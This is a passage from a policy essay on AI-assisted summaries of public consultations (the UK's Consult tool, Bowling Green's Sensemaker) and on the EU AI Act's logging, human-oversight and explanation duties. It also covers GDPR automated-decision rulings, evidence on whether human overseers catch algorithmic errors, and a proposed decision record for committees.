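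An average hides this kind of error. In an invented example, 1,000 people each make one point in answer to a question about cosmetic clinics. Twenty of them live on islands and say the new rules would force them to take a ferry to the nearest clinic. Consult assigns one theme to each answer.

| Theme | Answers that express it | Answers Consult gets right | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 600 | 570 | 95% |
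| Cost | 380 | 350 | 92% |
| Access from islands | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 924 | 92% |

With one theme per answer, each answer scores either 1 or 0, so the average F1 is 0.92. Finding all twenty islanders' answers would raise it only to 0.94. If Consult files the sixteen it missed under "cost" because they mention ferry fares, access from islands still ranks last of the three themes, so comparing rankings would not reveal the error either.

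Both evaluations use such comparisons to argue that Consult's errors hardly affect the findings. The benefits evaluation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, which would exclude the islanders. The evaluators reasoned that small changes in a rare theme's count can move it several places in the ranking, and that rare themes matter less to the overall findings. But consultations are also meant to find problems that officials had not thought of, which a single respondent may be enough to point out.

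Human review can change the order of even common themes. On one question in a Scottish consultation, Consult assigned 318 answers to its leading theme and 277 to the next. After the review, the second theme led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues consider the effect on the rankings negligible, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer after the review than before it.

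The benefits evaluation checked whether Consult overlooked one group more than others. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4 per cent of answers from people with a disability or health condition, and for the same share of answers from people without one. This suggests that Consult did not overlook disabled people as a group more than others, but it could still have missed an argument that only a few of them made.

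The Department for Transport's tool searches separately for rare themes, which it calls "golden insights". Officials also read a random sample of responses in case the tool has missed something. If they read 100 of the 1,000 answers in the example, they have a 12 per cent chance of missing all twenty islanders' answers. If only five islanders had written in, the chance would be 59 per cent.

### Voting on ideas in Bowling Green

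Warren County, Kentucky, expects to add as many people in the next 25 years as now live in the city of Bowling Green. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, gathered around 100 community leaders to plan for the growth. Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, then offered him a tool called Sensemaker, according to PBS. The county asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted to see over those 25 years. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas* says people could post ideas and vote on other people's from 14 February to 17 March 2025. According to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, 7,890 residents gave input 1,034,868 times, and the final report includes 3,940 unique ideas.

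They voted on Polis, an open-source platform that presents short statements one at a time. A participant can agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. Polis then sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes alone, ignoring the wording of the statements:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
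2. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, since hardly anyone votes on everything.
3. It finds the two dimensions along which participants differ most, a technique called principal component analysis, and places each participant on a map.
4. It divides the map into a few clusters of nearby participants, choosing the number of clusters that separates them most clearly.

Grouping voters can reveal opposition that a total would hide. Suppose 80 per cent of voters are in one group and all support a statement, while only one in ten of the remaining voters, who form a second group, support it. Overall support is 82 per cent, but a Polis measure of consensus that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement would give about 0.1. This helps a minority that is large and consistent enough to form a group, but not thirty people who share an unusual need and otherwise vote like their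 neighbours.

After the voting closed, Sensemaker used Google's Gemini model to group the ideas by theme, measure agreement and write a public report. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) says the report has 12 topics and 70 subtopics. The county used the report in BG 2050, an initiative in which community leaders identify shared priorities and recommend projects. Planners have also rearranged the results under the headings of the area's comprehensive plan. The report therefore informs later decisions by named bodies but does not make those decisions.

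Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that 83 per cent of residents surveyed believe the report will lead to a better plan. Google is promoting its own product, and the figure measures residents' hopes for the plan, not whether the report represents their ideas accurately.

### Where a view can drop out

Suppose thirty factory workers in Warren County want a bus that runs after the late shift, and one of them posts the idea. The idea could disappear at several points.

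A moderator could reject a statement about the late bus. Polis lets the organiser remove statements, usually because they are abusive, off topic or repetitive, or hold them back until someone approves them. A hurried moderator might treat the statement as a duplicate of "improve public transport". Bowling Green's total counts "unique" ideas, so someone or something presumably removed duplicates there too. To judge the result, a resident would need to know who removed them and by what rule.

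If moderators approve an idea that matters mainly to people who work late, few residents may see it. Each resident voted on about 130 ideas on average, roughly 3 per cent of the total. Each idea received about 260 votes, mostly from people who don't work late and might well pass on this one.

Sensemaker could then put the idea into a subtopic with about 55 others on average. If the summary mentions only strong support for public transport, a planner could respond with a daytime route that is no use to the workers.

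The same can happen with Consult when officials approve the themes. After the Scottish review, officials looked again at answers they had marked "Other" and found that the model's original long list had covered most of them. These arguments disappeared when the model and the officials shortened the list. The officials advised other departments to make fewer changes.

Officials can also exclude responses before anyone sorts them. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of the UK's 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department had classified 76 per cent of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the remaining responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans, compared with roughly one in five of all responses. The department was right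 to remove bots, but excluding these responses changed which side had the majority, so the filter's rules and error rate deserve as much scrutiny as the summary.

Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), suggests limiting each citizen to one contribution. This would make it harder to flood a consultation with submissions, but the organiser would have to check people's identities, which might deter those who want to criticise the government anonymously.

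### What a human moderator adds

When a person approves the themes or moderates the statements, the public has someone to question. A moderator can explain why the statement about the late bus was treated as a duplicate, and can restore it. Officials also know which decisions are coming, so the Scottish team separated the protected characteristics.

But moderators gain power over the agenda, because people can't vote on a statement they reject and no responses are sorted under a theme they delete. The knowledge that helped the Scottish officials split a theme could also help an official who favours a policy to merge three awkward objections under one bland heading. If the moderator is anonymous, nobody can ask whether they have a conflict of interest. People could ask this about Birmingham's advisory group, whose members included councillors who had campaigned against the Maccabi match.

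Moderators also get tired. The Scottish officials found approving the themes demanding and said it got no easier with practice. They worried that the list had to be perfect because they could not change it later. At the next stage, reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer, and 19 in the benefits test. Most answers were short, and reviewers spent longer on the long ones, so the short times don't prove carelessness. Still, the experiments with groups and the Department for Transport's two scores give reason to doubt that people who see the machine's answer first will catch most of its mistakes.

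Officials also face pressure to check less. When it published the Scottish results, the UK government promised that officials would "always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them". But the Scottish reviewers hoped they wouldn't have to check every answer in future, and the Department for Transport treats a formal check of its tool's sorting as optional, preferring officials to spend their time on the list of themes. This priority is sensible, because an argument missing from the list can't be counted properly in any answer. But officials should still check some of the sorting, and they should choose their sample partly from answers that were hard for the model to sort, because unusual arguments are most likely to be there.

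### Checking a summary against its sources

A dispute in Canada shows why the underlying responses need to be public. In early 2026 the federal innovation ministry published a summary of its consultation on AI strategy. It had used four companies' language models to analyse 64,600 responses to 26 questions. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticised the summary for omitting how many people held each view. The ministry claimed a success rate of at least 90 per cent in sorting responses, but did not explain what counted as success.

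The ministry also used AI to summarise 32 papers from its expert advisers, and it published those papers in full. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares them with the summary and finds that the experts criticised slow procurement and an overreliance on grants, while the summary replaced blunt advice with balanced language that acknowledged few trade-offs. Geist also relied on AI summaries of the papers, so his comparison could contain the same kind of error, but anyone can check it against the originals. Nobody outside the government can check how AI summarised the public's answers, because the ministry has not published them.

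Several safeguards are already in use:

- **Links to sources.** Consult's dashboard lets officials read the answers behind each theme. The Department for Transport's tool keeps an audit trail with a reason for each theme it creates or merges.
- **Open data and code.** Bowling Green's public report includes the residents' ideas, so a reader can look for the late bus. The Incubator for AI has published Consult's code.
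- **Correction by participants.** Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that analyses recorded group discussions while the participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation.

Links from a summary to its sources can show that a claim has support. To find out what the summary left out, people also need links from each response to the themes it counted towards. Consult already holds this information. A department could send each respondent the themes assigned to their answer and a way to object, so an islander who saw only "cost" would know what had gone wrong. Moderators could also publish their rules and a list of rejected statements with reasons, leaving out abusive text and personal details.

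### Who answers for a faulty summary

The body that adopts the policy should answer first, because it chose to rely on the summary. The Department for Transport accepts this and states that the human decision-maker remains accountable. But a respondent may have no way to complain about the summary itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that Consult has no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to the department running the consultation. That is formally correct, but if a respondent's argument never reaches the minister, the respondent has lost the chance to influence the decision before there is one to appeal.

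English law offers some protection. According to The Consultation Institute, the Gunning principles, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014, require decision-makers to conscientiously take the results of a consultation into account. In its record of Consult, the government mentions legal concerns about whether officials can use AI and still ensure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

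A High Court case about experimental traffic orders, reported by Local Government Lawyer, suggests how a challenge to an AI summary might go, although the case did not involve AI. The court did not find the consultation process unfair, because that would have required something to have gone "clearly and radically wrong", but it did find fault with how the council had considered the responses. Someone whose argument was left out of an AI summary would probably do better to challenge how the responses were considered, provided they could show that the argument mattered and that the decision-maker never saw it. They would struggle to prove this without a record that links responses to themes.

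Officials who approve the themes are also responsible for gaps they could have noticed, and the Incubator for AI is responsible for telling departments about weaknesses it knows of. It did so in Scotland's case by publishing the finding that Consult rarely spots missing themes. A department that now uses Consult without looking for missing themes can't plead ignorance under Thompson's standard of negligence.

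The water review shows how accountability can fail when an independent body runs the consultation. The government credits Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*, ministers say the Commission decides whether to publish the submissions. Ministers therefore have to answer for the policy, but they leave the Commission to decide whether anyone can check the summary against what people wrote.

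## The EU's rules on logs and human oversight

In the consultations, governments chose how closely to check the software and which records to publish. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves them less choice when a system affects someone's job, benefits or liberty. It requires logs, human oversight and, for many decisions, an explanation to the person affected. Most of these duties do not apply yet, and they concern the system much more than the committee that uses it.

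### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components in products that need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. The others appear in Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

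The hiring panel's ranking model is on the list, because Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Annex III also covers software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits or must repay them. That would probably include the Dutch risk model, though its builders could argue that it only chose whom to check. Software that sorts consultation responses is not listed, so these duties would not apply to a tool like Consult, even in an EU country.

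A provider can also exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the ranking model does. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

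### Who owes each duty

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the hiring case, the vendor is the provider and the council is the deployer.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | Building the system so that it can record events throughout its lifetime |
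| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Keeping them for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The provider makes oversight possible; the deployer assigns competent people to it |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Mainly public bodies and private suppliers of public services | Identifying who could suffer harm, and how, before first using the system |
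| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Explaining the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected |

Logs must help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 12*, describes the aim as a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose. But as the AAI Institute points out in its guidance for developers, the Act does not specify which data most systems should record. It sets a minimum list only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. No rule expressly requires a hiring tool's log to name anyone who checked the ranking.

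Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The Dutch risk model came into use in 2013, and the first parliamentary committee to question ministers and officials about the scandal did not report until December 2020. Other laws may require logs to be kept longer, and a council can choose to do so, but a rejected applicant who discovers the problem a year later may find that the log no longer exists.

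Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The Act doesn't explain how a committee should divide this work. If the council names all five panel members as overseers, each may assume that another has checked the ranking. The Act has a better rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks prevent one person from simply agreeing with another, although two people can still make the same mistake.

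The impact assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Banks that use AI for credit scoring and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also carry one out. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, but when an assessment is done matters more than what form it takes. The Dutch benefits department, for example, adopted its data protection assessment after it had shut its model down.

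The right to an explanation would help the applicant in 140th place. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. It lets a person ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them. The applicant would therefore learn that a model had ranked her and could ask what part it played in the decision.

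BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation, rightly argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. "The system compared your application with the published criteria" would not help any of the two hundred applicants do that, because it would be true of all of them. She needs to know that the model did not recognise her institute and that no panel member looked into it.

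### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a company could buy an old design in 2029 and still fall outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the council buys its ranking model in 2026 and the vendor never redesigns it, the panel could use it for almost four years without these duties applying.

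It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers decisions that rely on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III already identifies those systems clearly enough, while a council could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The council's reading seems slightly stronger, because the right depends on a legal category that has not taken effect, but a court would have to settle it.

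### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract with the person, or if a law authorises them with safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

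An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each result. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this harder. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it explained its methods in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

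SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided what to do with the score. The CJEU rejected this argument, as the National Law Review reports. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had reached it.

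According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. The judgment makes the agency answerable for its credit scores even though somebody else sends the refusal letter, but it does not ban the scores.

The hiring panel took the model's top ten as its shortlist and opened hardly any of the other 190 applications. The ranking was in effect the decision for almost all of those 190 people, even though five people signed the shortlist. The panel's judgement could still change the result for the ten who got interviews. The same ranking may therefore count as an automated decision about some applicants and as advice about others.

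A committee whose members read every file is harder to assess. Suppose five members vote on whether to reject an applicant, and two of them always follow the model. The other three judge independently, and each has an even chance of agreeing with it. Three votes are enough, so the model's recommendation fails only if all three independent members vote against it:

1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

If two of five members always follow the score and the other three judge independently, the score's recommendation wins a majority seven times out of eight. If all five judged independently, it would win half the time. Two passive members can thus give a score far more influence than their two votes suggest. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the independent members find every case evenly balanced, but it shows why a court should look beyond the fact that most members read the file.

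A court also cannot infer heavy reliance from agreement alone, since a good model and a careful committee will often agree. It would need to know what the members thought before they saw the score. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and it did not deal with committees. If the council runs the model itself, it has both the score and the power to act on it, so there is less need to look for a second decision-maker.

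### Penalties and compensation

People can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act. Providers and deployers that neglect their main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and under the Omnibus that authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination could therefore get help from a body with more access to documents than she has.

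None of these rules entitles her to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for people harmed by committees, because its preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the harmful decision. The Commission's reason was that such harm is no harder to trace than usual, but the Birmingham and NEH cases suggest that it can be.

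The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system may have to pay compensation even if it was not careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or lost income on their own. The rejected applicant would have to rely on national equality law or on the GDPR, which allows compensation for harm from unlawful processing of personal data.

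### Whether people can oversee the systems

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules like these can make matters worse. He says most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. If lawmakers still assume that oversight works, agencies feel safe adopting tools they should have rejected, and vendors and policymakers face less pressure to answer for the harm. The overseer then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

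Green wants agencies to prove beforehand that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public, or its representatives, would then have to approve the plan.

Poland offers some of the clearest field evidence for his first objection. From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks, who could change the profile, did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Even if every change was right, the clerks could have caught all the errors only if the software was wrong about fewer than six people in a thousand. An error rate that low is hard to believe for a short questionnaire about someone's prospects of work.

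A higher rate of overrides isn't necessarily better, because overrides can introduce bias. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the rules recommended release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges often overrode the recommendation, and among defendants at moderate risk, they did so more often for Black people than for similar white people.

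The best field evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

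The hotline staff did better than the Polish clerks because they could judge the score against the caller's account and the family's records. Overriding the score was also an ordinary part of their job. The Polish clerks had little time and, according to Niklas and colleagues, feared trouble with their supervisors. The Dutch caseworkers had even less information with which to judge the selection, because they saw neither the score nor the reasons for it.

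More recent experiments support Green's pessimism about bias, though they took place outside real institutions. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with AI recommendations that favoured one racial group. Participants favoured the same group up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose candidates from all groups at equal rates.

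Defenders of human oversight reply that we can learn what it needs from its failures. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions: the overseer must have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. Allegheny's staff seem to have met most of these. McDonald, whose name was on the NEH notices, knew that some of the reasons were bad but had given up the power to act on that knowledge.

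Green's first objection is too broad if he means that no oversight can work, but his second remains strong. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, yet a provider can offer a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a button for rejecting the output without showing that real users reject the right outputs. The Act should require a test in which overseers receive some wrong recommendations, and the impact assessment should include the results. An agency whose staff catch one planted error in ten would then struggle to claim that human review makes the tool safe.

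### What a log would show the appeals board

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool records every file the panel opens, which is more than the law clearly requires. An invented log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 to 10:09:40 |
| System | Ranking model, version 4.2 |
| User | Account of the panel's chair |
| Input | 200 applications |
| Output | 200 ranks; application 117 in 140th place |
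| Warning | Application 117: institute not recognised |
| Files opened | The 12 highest-ranked applications |
| Changes to the ranking | None |
| Action | Top ten exported as the shortlist |

The appeals board could learn from this that the model's output included a warning about the institute, that nobody using the chair's account opened the application, and that the panel spent under seven and a half minutes on twelve files, or about 37 seconds on each. The vendor could use the version number to run the application through the same model again and find out whether it would have been shortlisted if the model had recognised the institute.

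But the same entry could result from very different meetings. All five members might have accepted the list in silence. One might have objected that the model was bad at judging foreign qualifications, and the chair might have dismissed her objection because the interviews were the next day. Or the members might have read all 200 applications on paper the week before and used the ranking only to confirm their choice. The log would be the same in each case because the members were talking to each other and only one person was using the computer.

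A more detailed log wouldn't solve this. Even if it included each member's clicks and a transcript, it wouldn't show whether a silent member agreed, was bored or had decided that arguing with the chair was pointless. The board needs the members to state their reasons before they know that anyone will complain.

### A decision record to go with the log

Article 86 already gives deployers a reason to keep such a record. They must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and a log can't show what role the ranking played in a discussion. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, is a manual for organisations responding to requests for these explanations. A panel that kept only the final list will find it hard to respond honestly.

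A record for the hiring panel needs eight items. The examples are written as if one member, Elif, had objected and another, Farid, had been the named overseer.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who decides, and by what rule | Five members, by majority; the chair answers to the appeals board |
| Each member's view before seeing the AI's output | Elif read a random sample of 20 applications and marked 117 as strong |
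| What the AI did | Ranked all 200 applications against the published requirements; reference to the log |
| Who checked what, against which source | Farid looked up the institute in the national register and found it there |
| Objections and replies | Elif asked to add 117; the chair replied that ten interviews were enough |
| Changes of mind | Two members had also liked 117 but withdrew their support because of its rank |
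| Votes and reasons | Four to one for the top ten, with a sentence from each member |
| Power to stop, and how to appeal | Farid could suspend use of the ranking; applicants have 60 days to appeal |

With this record, the board would know whom to question. The chair would have to explain why she kept a ranking that Farid had shown to be wrong about this applicant, and Farid would have to explain why he did not suspend it. The two members who changed their minds would have to say what they learned from the rank that they could not learn from the application. Elif should not share the blame, because she did what she could.

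Members should record their first views before they see the AI's output, and the rest of the record during the meeting or the same day. Each member should confirm their own entry, and later corrections should leave the original visible. If a language model drafts the minutes, members must be able to correct its account of what they meant. The council should keep the record and the log together until the time for appeals has passed and any case has ended, even if that takes longer than six months.

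There are good objections to all this. Members who know that an appeals board may read their words may speak less freely, or decide in private and write up a tidy version afterwards. People can also be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong about what moved them. And a panel that makes hundreds of small decisions can't write eight entries for each.

The council can answer the last objection by keeping full records only for decisions with serious effects and for a random sample of the others. It can give the appeals board, but not the press, access to members' names. The risk of invented reasons is harder to remove. The best protection is to record members' views before the discussion, when they can't easily adapt them to the result.

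### A general-purpose assistant and a committee paper

The Birmingham police used Copilot to research a report, and British police are outside the AI Act. If an officer in an EU country did the same, the Act's logging and oversight duties would probably not apply. Annex III includes some police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or the risk that a person will offend. Looking up a club's earlier matches for a safety committee is neither of these, even though the committee's advice could exclude hundreds of supporters.

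The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The guidelines can clarify the Act's categories but can't add one for committee research.

The Act's other duties don't fill the gap. Its rules for general-purpose models concern the developer's documentation and safety work, not what an individual user asked. Its transparency rules require labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but only if someone publishes the text, so they don't cover a confidential report to a committee. Published text is also exempt if a person has reviewed it and an editor takes responsibility for it. The duty to support staff's AI literacy does apply, because it covers every AI system used at work, but the Omnibus weakened it, and employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. A short course on false search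 results might satisfy the duty, even if the officer forgot what it taught.

If the hiring panel asked the same assistant to rank the applicants, the council would take over the provider's duties, because Article 25 transfers them to a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The council would then be responsible for the technical documentation, the logs and the design of human oversight for a product whose workings it can't inspect. The original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly told customers not to turn the system into a high-risk one. Few panel members who paste applications into a chatbot will realise that they may be making their employer the provider of a high-risk AI system.

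This makes sense as product regulation, since a vendor can only prepare for uses it knows about. It works less well for committees, because a factual error can do as much damage as a bad ranking. A duty to keep a decision record would arise from the decision itself, whatever tool the committee used. In Birmingham, the officer would have had to enter a source for the West Ham match, and anyone who checked it would have found that there was no such match.
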